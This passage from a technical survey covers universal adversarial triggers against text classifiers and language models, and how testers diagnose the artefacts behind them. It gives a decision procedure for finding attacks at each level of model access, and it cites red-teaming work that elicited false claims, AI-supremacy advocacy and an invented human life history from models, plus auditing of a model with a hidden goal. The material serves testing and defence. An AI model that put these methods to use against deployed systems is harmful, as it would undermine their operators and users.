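| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| Phi-1.5 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 5.2 |
| TinyLlama | 15.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 |

The suffix from Qwen, the most accurate of the three models, transferred best to both of the others. Some suffixes raised accuracy on individual tasks; the one from Phi raised TinyLlama's accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 13 points. The researchers did not test random suffixes, so some of these losses may come from putting any ten tokens before the answer. According to the abstract, the suffixes transfer better than earlier triggers, but the researchers made that comparison only for Qwen.

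*SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports that some triggers tuned on open models also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. It also reports that triggers transferred better from Qwen to Llama models than from Llama to Qwen. The researchers suspect that triggers tuned on a more resistant model generalise better. The results for small models fit this idea, but three models are too few to test it.

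A trigger can also work on new questions. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tuned readable triggers on one set of questions with GPT-3.5 and found that they transferred well to two other sets, one of them medical. For suffixes aimed at refusals, Liu and colleagues cite a study that found poor and inconsistent transfer among 13 open models.

### The options side by side

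In this table, D marks cells based on a direct comparison between the columns, and S marks cells based on separate studies. The S cells cannot be used to rank the methods, because those studies used different targets and rules. The access row follows from how the methods work.

| | Gradient search | Reinforcement learning | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Probabilities; labels give a much weaker signal | Weights or probabilities of another model; labels from the target to check the result |
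| Queries | None to an outside service (S) | 6,400 or more for a PPO suffix; 320,000 or more for an editing policy (S) | None for replacement rules; 43–116 per text for GBDA on news and reviews (S) |
| Readability | Nonsense unless the search favours fluent text (S) | Depends on the fluency reward (S) | Same as the attack on the source model (S) |
| Diversity | One trigger per run, or many edits of one text with GBDA (S) | Many texts with soft Q-learning, few with policy gradient (S) | Same as the attack on the source model (S) |
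| Strength | 13 points lost with Wallace's search (D) | 19 points lost with PPO (D) | BERT's accuracy 2.6–8.8%, against 2.5–4.7% with its own weights (D) |
| Success on other models | 14–51 points lost from LSTM to BERT (S) | 5–21 points lost between small language models (S) | Best when the tokenizers match (S) |

### A decision procedure

Whatever access the tester has to the model, they should first try a few hundred random or hand-written texts, since random sequences sometimes worked in Song and colleagues' tests.

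A tester who has the weights should run a gradient search from several starting points and test the shortlisted tokens on the model. If the loss stops falling, an evolutionary search on the same copy of the model needs only more computation and may find combinations that the gradient estimate misses. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra work if the tester wants many different attacks, or if part of the system, such as a rule-based filter, blocks gradients. The texts from the gradient search could also be used as training data for soft Q-learning.

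If the target returns probabilities but not weights, the tester should first send it triggers found on other models, which takes one query per input. The most promising triggers can then seed an evolutionary search. That search is a good default for finding a single text, given that Liu and colleagues spent only about $3 on each of theirs. Training a generator makes sense when the tester needs more than one text, and training an editing policy does when there are thousands of texts to attack.

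A tester who sees only answers should start with transfer, using several surrogates with different tokenizers. Once a transferred text flips some answers, the share of inputs it flips can guide further search, even though each answer is all or nothing. This takes many queries, because distinguishing a suffix that flips 12% of inputs from one that flips 9% requires about 800 inputs for each. If no transferred text flips any answers, it is better to use the next queries to test texts from a surrogate with another tokenizer than to search blindly.

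## Working out what a successful attack reveals

Suppose a tester has found a suffix that flips 40% of held-out decisions, and reviewers agree that the flips are errors. The tester still doesn't know why the suffix works. The model may have learned a shortcut from its training data or inherited a weakness from a pretrained part, or the suffix may exploit an accident of one training run. Each cause needs a different repair. Seven steps help to tell them apart:

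1. Collect several attacks from separate searches.
2. Find what they share, such as a word, a topic or a grammatical form.
3. Delete and reorder the words to see which ones the attack needs.
4. Replace the suspected cue with something similar that should fail if the suspicion is right.
5. Check whether the cue goes with one label in the training data.
6. Try the attack on a second model that shares only some parts with the first, such as its data or its embeddings.
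7. Remove the supposed cause, retrain, and attack the new model with both the old attacks and a fresh search.

Wallace and colleagues took most of these steps with their triggers, although they did not retrain any model.

### Words that go with a label

The five best single words found for Entailment pairs were "nobody", "never", "sad", "scared" and "championship". On one of the three models, "nobody" changed 99% of answers to Contradiction and "never" changed 96%, while the other three words each changed at least 94% to Neutral. The best words for Neutral pairs were "nobody", "nothing", "none", "sleeps" and "sleeping", which all mostly produced Contradiction.

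The words that produce Contradiction are about absence or sleep. To build SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there or that the people in it are asleep, so these words probably became common under Contradiction. A model can use this kind of link, called a dataset artefact, to predict the label without reading the premise. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 67% accuracy, about twice what guessing would achieve.

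Wallace and colleagues measured the link between a word and a label with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})} = \log\frac{p(\text{class}\mid\text{word})}{p(\text{class})}.$$

PMI is zero if the word is as common under this label as it is overall, and positive if it is more common.

In an invented example, each label accounts for a third of all hypothesis words. "Nobody" occurs 300 times, 285 of them under Contradiction, 10 under Neutral and 5 under Entailment. Its PMI with Contradiction is log(0.95/0.333), or 1.05. A word that occurs only twice, both times under Contradiction, has the highest possible PMI, which is log 3, or 1.10. PMI therefore ranks this rare word above "nobody", although both occurrences could easily have fallen under Contradiction by chance.

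The usual correction is smoothing. Wallace's group added 100 to each word's count under every label. "Nobody" then has a count of 385 out of 600 under Contradiction and a PMI of 0.65, while the rare word has 102 out of 302 and a PMI of 0.01.

The ten best triggers for producing Contradiction all ranked above the 97th percentile of PMI with that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten best for Neutral ranked above the 98th. This pattern was much weaker for Entailment, which triggers rarely produce. Only five of its ten best triggers ranked above the 95th percentile, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd.

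The researchers then skipped the search and took words from the top of the PMI list for Contradiction. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of Entailment hypotheses cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

The artefact explanation predicts this result, but the experiment needs a control. The random word sequences that Song and colleagues tried also brought accuracy on Entailment pairs to zero, and the hand-picked word "spaghetti" cut it to 20%. Perhaps almost any stray word makes a classifier less likely to predict Entailment. Testing words with middling PMI would have shown how much of the drop comes from the artefact.

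The direction of the errors is better evidence. A merely irrelevant word should produce Neutral, yet "sleeping" in front of Neutral hypotheses produced Contradiction 84% of the time. (Some of those answers may be right, if the premise describes someone who is awake.)

### Why few attacks produce Entailment

The best words for attacking Contradiction pairs all worked by changing the model's answer to Neutral. Entailment answers fell from 5.1% to below 3%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap explains why flips to Entailment are hard. NLI models tend to answer Entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and one fixed word cannot match a word in every premise.

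They did not test this, but a tester could copy a few words from each Contradiction pair's premise into its hypothesis and, for comparison, copy in the same number of words from another premise instead. If the explanation is right, only the first change should make Entailment more common.

Overlap with the premise cannot be the only way to get the answer Entailment, since the generator that Guo and colleagues trained got it for 97% of premises without seeing any of them. However, that generator wrote the entire hypothesis, whereas a trigger is only added to a sentence that contradicts the premise.

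### How much of an attack word statistics explain

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) give rough numbers for this in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*. They attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service, trying to make unfair clauses pass as fair, as a company might want to do. The data came from 100 contracts with 20,417 clauses, about nine in ten of them fair.

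The researchers compared a gradient search with two lists of words drawn only from the training data. The first list held the eight words with the highest PMI with the label Fair. The second used local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the joint frequency of the word and the label:

$$\text{LMI}(\text{word},\text{class}) = p(\text{word},\text{class})\times \text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class}).$$

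In the invented example, "nobody" has an unsmoothed LMI about 136 times that of the rare word (285 × 1.047 against 2 × 1.099).

| Text inserted into unfair clauses | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Eight words with the highest PMI | about 76% |
| Eight words with the highest LMI | about 60% |
| Eight-token trigger from gradient search | 16.9% |

The LMI words caused about a third of the drop that the search did, and they can be found from the training data alone, without access to the model. The other two thirds must come from something that single-word counts don't capture, such as combinations of words or the word fragments that the search could use.

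The weak result for PMI shows how badly rare words can distort the ranking. Li, Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, which gives a PMI formula without smoothing. In their Yelp data, "Horrible" occurs 4,158 times, all but 22 of them in negative reviews, but it ranks only 311,571st out of roughly 747,000 words. Hundreds of thousands of rarer words must have ranked above it because they occurred only in negative reviews.

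This weakens one of their conclusions. They report that networks built on self-attention, in which each word's representation draws on all the others, resist dataset artefacts. They tested this on film reviews, using the five words with the highest PMI. These words never fooled the self-attention model but fooled a convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, up to 50% of the time. But the top five words in such a ranking probably appeared only a few times in the training data, so this was a weak test.

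They also report that the triggers found on self-attention models are not artefacts. However, the published counts put only 1 of 30 occurrences of "mess" in negative film reviews, but all 10 occurrences of "refreshingly". The two classes appear to be swapped. If so, "mess" is a strong sign of a negative review, and the self-attention model did rely on it.

### Reading comprehension

Word statistics explain much less about the triggers for SQuAD, where the model picks the answer to a question from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues computed the PMI between the type of question and the four tokens on either side of each correct answer. For "why" questions, "because" ranked first among the tokens before the answers, and the trigger found by the search contained it too. But the same trigger contained "how", which never occurred near those answers.

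Next they built 20 random triggers from the ten highest-ranked words for each question type and kept the best. They also shuffled the triggers from the search ten times and moved them from the start of the paragraph to the end. The table gives the share of questions for which the model picked the planted answer.

| Question type | Words chosen by PMI | Trigger from search | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best of ten | Moved to the end |
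|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.0% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 25.5% | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 29.1% | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 19.9% | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

Word order clearly matters for the "why" trigger, since shuffling its words destroyed the attack. The shuffled "who" and "where" triggers kept about four fifths of their success on average, so the presence of their words matters more than the order. The paper's conclusion that the models are sensitive to word order therefore doesn't explain all four triggers.

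Question type explains more. The researchers cut every question down to its first word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The model then gave the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model evidently selects a phrase of the right type, and the trigger makes the planted phrase the best candidate. With the full question, the remaining words often led the model to a different phrase.

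A bare "When?" has no correct answer, so these successes show a preference rather than an error. The test also doesn't include the planted answer without the surrounding words, which would show whether the preference comes from the trigger or just from the answer's position at the top of the paragraph.

The attacks mostly still worked when the planted answer was replaced with another of the same type. A different name reduced the success rate for "who" from 48% to 41%, and a different date raised it for "when" from 44% to 45%. This fits type matching, but a stronger test would plant an answer of the wrong type. If a date in the "where" trigger worked as well as a city, type matching would be ruled out.

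### Trying a second model

If two models trained on the same data both fail on a trigger, the data may be the cause, but if only one fails, the cause is probably in that model. Deleting words from the trigger can help to separate the two cases. Deleting any word from a SQuAD trigger made it weaker on the model that Wallace and colleagues had used to find it. On a second model, which used ELMo embeddings, deleting some of the words made the triggers stronger, because the search had added words that suited only the first model. The success rate of the "where" trigger rose from 31% to 51%.

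Two models can also have the same weakness because they share parts. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and self-attention networks for sentiment and news classification. Each network either learned its own word embeddings or used fixed ones from GloVe, FastText or BERT. GloVe and FastText give each word a single vector, while BERT's vector for a word depends on its context.

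Pretrained embeddings sometimes made a model much easier to attack. On Yelp reviews, triggers fooled the self-attention network 15% of the time when it had learned its own embeddings, 97% with GloVe and 98% with FastText. On news, the self-attention network was not easy to fool with the standard gradient search, whichever embeddings it used.

Triggers also tended to transfer between networks with the same embeddings. The researchers scored transfer by dividing each trigger's success on a new model by the success of a direct attack on that model. On Yelp, a trigger from the FastText LSTM scored 0.80 and 0.42 on the other two FastText networks, but only 0 to 0.20 on the GloVe networks. On film reviews, FastText triggers also transferred well to GloVe networks, scoring 0.70 to 1.00, but scored only 0.02 to 0.12 on BERT networks.

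Transfer between two GloVe models is poor evidence that the training data are at fault, because the shared embeddings could also explain it. A tester who suspects the data should pick a second model with different embeddings and the same training data. A model with the same embeddings and different data would test whether the embeddings are at fault.

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* found the reverse, with architecture mattering more than embeddings. That study used attacks tailored to one input at a time. A fixed trigger isn't tailored to any particular sentence, so it may depend more on how the model represents the trigger words. No experiment has compared the two kinds of attack directly.

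### Triggers mined from the model

If the weakness is in the model's weights, a tester should be able to find it without any real data. Singla and colleagues tried this with gradients. They started with a row of filler words and replaced them one by one to make the model as confident as possible of a chosen class. They call the resulting text a class impression. The class impression for positive film reviews consists of words such as "energizes", "captivating" and "artistry". They then searched for triggers that changed the model's answers on 300 to 400 of these artificial texts, and tested the triggers on real texts.

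Triggers found with artificial texts worked about as well as those found with real data. On SNLI, both searches found "nobody", which cut one model's accuracy on Entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%. When the artificial texts had only a hypothesis and no premise, the search found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which left accuracy below 1%. The model had evidently learned to judge hypotheses by their words alone. The film-review results are less informative because one trigger contains "useless", an open criticism of the film.

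Words from the class impressions also worked as triggers. Adding "nap", from an impression of Contradiction, to Entailment pairs cut accuracy from 91% to 2%. Words from impressions of Entailment took accuracy on Contradiction pairs only from 79% to about 70%. (The paper's text describes the strong effect as running the other way, but the starting accuracies fit the reading given here.)

Singla and colleagues conclude that a tester can find the same artefacts by examining either the dataset or the model, but their figures support a weaker link between the two. The words in SNLI class impressions had an average PMI percentile of 68 to 71, where random words would average 50. Many of the words the model treats as typical of a class are therefore not especially typical of it in the data.

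Li and colleagues needed only one real text, to which they added noise. On film reviews, 16 of 21 trigger words matched those from a search with full data, compared with 2 of 6 on news and 1 of 8 on Yelp. The lower overlap on news and Yelp could mean that those models have many different weaknesses, or that a larger vocabulary offers more words with the same effect.

### The name in the MultiNLI attack

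The best hypothesis from Guo and colleagues' generator, "the person X is X", contained a hyphenated name that also appeared in the generator's other successful hypotheses. The name may be an artefact of MultiNLI that the classifier links with Entailment, but its recurrence does not establish this.

The attack shows only that this classifier gives a high entailment score to certain sentences that contain the name. The attack sentence is also close to a tautology, so a classifier that had never seen the name might accept it too. Two small changes would distinguish the effect of the name from the effect of the near-tautology.

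| Hypothesis | If the name is the cue | If the tautology is the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Another name in the same tautology | Score falls | Score stays high |
| The same name in an ordinary claim, such as "X is in the garden" | Score stays high | Score falls |

If both scores fell, the classifier would be responding to the combination. If both stayed high, it might accept almost any short sentence with a name in it, and the tester would need to try a sentence without a name.

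If the name turns out to be the cue, the tester would still have to count how often it occurs under each label. A name that occurs three times in the training data, always under Entailment, has the highest possible PMI without smoothing but a score of almost zero with it. Three examples may also be too few to explain the effect. The effect might instead come from the name splitting into unusual tokens, or from RoBERTa's pretraining. Testing the name on a second classifier, one trained on MultiNLI but started from a different pretrained model, would help to decide between these explanations.

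### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

A good diagnosis lets a tester predict what retraining will do. Suppose "cats" causes errors because it occurs mostly in hypotheses labelled Contradiction. The tester could remove hypotheses until "cats" is equally common under all three labels, and then retrain the model. The effect of "cats" should shrink, while the effect of "sleeping", which the tester left alone, should remain.

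Researchers more often add successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. This worked for the replacement rules of Ribeiro and colleagues, probably because each rule described a single change, so the model had something specific to unlearn.

Training on attacked examples failed to stop the attack in Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues' *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), where a genetic search replaced words in film reviews with near-synonyms. The researchers added 1,000 attacked reviews to a training set of 25,000 and trained a new model from scratch. The model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but the attack worked just as well as before on new reviews.

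Alzantot and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of their attacks. The model could also have memorised the 1,000 reviews, which made up only 4% of the data. Correct answers on the old attacks are therefore weak evidence that retraining removed the weakness, and only a new search against the retrained model can show whether it did.

*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* describes a larger retraining experiment with a paraphrasing policy called TPRL. The policy's reward gives equal weight to the classifier's lack of confidence in the correct label and to a score for whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. The researchers added the paraphrases to the training data of five classifiers, on up to five datasets each, and retrained each classifier from scratch.

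Accuracy on the original test sets rose in 19 of 23 cases and fell in four. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +2.8 points and averaged +0.5. The paper reports one training run per case, so many of the smaller changes could be noise. Paraphrases from the same model before reinforcement learning are a useful control. On news and five-way sentiment, TPRL's paraphrases were at most 0.7 points better than these, and slightly worse in two of nine comparisons. Targeting the classifier's weaknesses therefore added little over ordinary paraphrasing on these tasks.

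The policies were also interchangeable as sources of training data. On film reviews, the classifier DeBERTa reached 95.8% accuracy after training on paraphrases meant to fool it, and 96.2% after training on paraphrases meant to fool BERT-Large. Either the two models have the same weaknesses, or the paraphrases help as extra data whichever model they target.

On TPRL's own attack texts, retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 13 points, but no classifier got above 50%. Some of these texts have the wrong label, so the low accuracy is not clear evidence that the weakness survived retraining. Annotators judged that only 72% of 36 sampled film-review attacks had kept the original sentiment. If that rate held everywhere, a perfect classifier would score only about 72%. The retrained classifiers would also have learned from some wrong labels, which makes the experiment a poor test of what caused the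 original errors.

### Whether universal attacks show global behaviour

Wallace and colleagues argue that universal triggers reveal general patterns in a model because they work regardless of the rest of the input. That argument holds for the inputs tested when the trigger is present.

However, it doesn't identify the pattern, since many patterns can produce the same flips. The seven steps solve this problem, provided each test could come out against the favoured explanation. Liu and colleagues ran such a test when they added a warning to the questions for Jev, and the result counted against the idea that the suffixes work as instructions.

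Another difficulty is that a search finds the failures it can reach most easily. A search for fixed words will never find the overlap shortcut, however often the model uses it, because exploiting overlap requires a different text for each premise. If a search doesn't find a weakness, the model may still have it.

Repeating a search helps only if the repeats differ. Wallace and colleagues found that random restarts ended with similar losses, so several effective triggers existed. But all the restarts used the same method. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a similar problem with AI agents that investigate a model with a hidden goal. A single agent tended to stick to its early hypotheses and solved the task 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

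A successful attack shows that a failure exists but not how often it occurs. Ordinary reviewers won't write a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes", for example. Diagnosing the attack can help estimate the frequency when the cue behind the failure is a word that people use. Suppose "cats" occurs in 0.5% of ordinary Entailment pairs, and the classifier gets 30% of those wrong compared with 10% of the rest. The cue then accounts for extra errors on about 0.1% of Entailment pairs. The tester can measure this without an attack by comparing error rates on ordinary held-out inputs with and without the word.

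### Investigator models

Language models that write free text have no fixed list of labels, so the tester has to name the behaviour to look for. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Xiang Lisa Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write prompts that bring out a named behaviour in another. One of the behaviours was making false statements, with Llama-3.1 8B as the target. The researchers turned common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, into 3,600 descriptions of a false answer.

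The investigator works backwards. It first writes a response containing the false claim, then a prompt that might lead the target to give that response. The researchers began by training it through imitation to predict ordinary prompts from the target's responses to them.

The next step is preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which the paper treats as a form of reinforcement learning. The investigator writes several prompts for the same response, and the target's probabilities show which of them makes the response more likely. Training then raises the investigator's probability of writing the better prompt relative to the worse one.

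DPO tended to collapse onto a single trick, such as asking the target to repeat a text. The researchers therefore trained further rounds with a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have written:

$$r(x,y) = \log p_m(y\mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{prev}}(x\mid y).$$

Here $p_m(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the average of the earlier investigators, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In a test on ordinary web text, DPO lowered the entropy of the prompts from 0.90 to 0.40, and combining four rounds raised it to 1.43. This addresses the objection that a search favours some failures over others, because the penalty pushes each round towards prompts that earlier rounds did not find.

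With 25 prompts per false claim, the investigator succeeded on 81.7% of claims after imitation alone, 83.7% after DPO and 85.2% with all rounds combined. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised this to 93%. Most of the success therefore came from imitation and from the number of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 7.4% per prompt would give 85.2%, and 6.6% would give 81.7%.

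Some of the successes may not be real errors. One target claim was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the story by describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva that alters DNA. A reader would call that fiction. The judge of whether a response supported the false claim was also Llama-3.1 8B, and the investigator had trained on its scores. Li and colleagues report no human check of the false statements, so the 85% has the same weakness as an attack success rate without relabelling.

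When a behaviour is rare, rewards are again sparse. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that introduces research groups to job applicants, says that the lab Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train investigator models to write realistic prompts. The reward is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the target's responses fit a description. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the bound uses responses from a separate proposal model, which makes the reward smoother.

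A standard way to derive such a bound is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[s(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log s(y) + \log p(y) - \log q(y)\big],$$

where $p$ is the target's distribution over responses to a prompt, $q$ is the proposal model's, and $s(y)$ scores how well response $y$ fits the description. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in a million responses and another once in 10,000. With 100 samples from each, the tester will almost certainly see nothing and give both prompts a reward of zero. If the proposal model always writes the response in question, the bound is −13.8 for the first prompt and −9.2 for the second, so training can tell which one is better. The tester needs the target's probability for a given text, which open-weight models provide and many commercial services do not.

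Such a bound covers the prompts the investigator writes, but it does not measure how often users write similar ones. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, come closer to answering that question by searching for categories of ordinary requests instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, such as a request in Chinese for a timeline of future technology. One model writes categories, and a second writes requests that fit them. Both learned from 1.4 million real user queries.

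In the reinforcement-learning version, each category receives a reward from the target's responses to 16 requests, and policy gradient updates only the model that writes categories. The model that writes requests stays fixed, so training does not push it toward strange wordings. Each run used 102,400 queries, enough for 6,400 categories.

A second algorithm builds the deletion step into the search. It describes the current category as a list of attributes, samples requests that fit only some of them, and keeps the five requests with the worst responses. A language model then writes a new category from what those five have in common, so attributes that don't contribute to the failure tend to drop out.

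The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles, such as that a model should not claim to have a human life history. Both algorithms beat random sampling of categories in every comparison. On GPT-4.1 Mini, for the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best category averaged 1.5 with random sampling, 10.9 with reinforcement learning and 10.1 with the second algorithm. The scores come from a trained reward model and have no natural unit, so they do not measure the share of responses that broke the principle.

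One category was requests for an essay about the Spring Festival, and Claude Sonnet 4 responded with fond memories of a childhood in China. Whether this counts as a false statement depends on whether the user wanted a first-person essay.

A category makes the frequency of failures easier to estimate because a developer can count how many real requests fit it. If one request in 100,000 fits a category and the target fails on 30% of those, ten million requests a day would produce about 30 failures. Rahn and colleagues make this argument in general terms but do not estimate how common their categories are.
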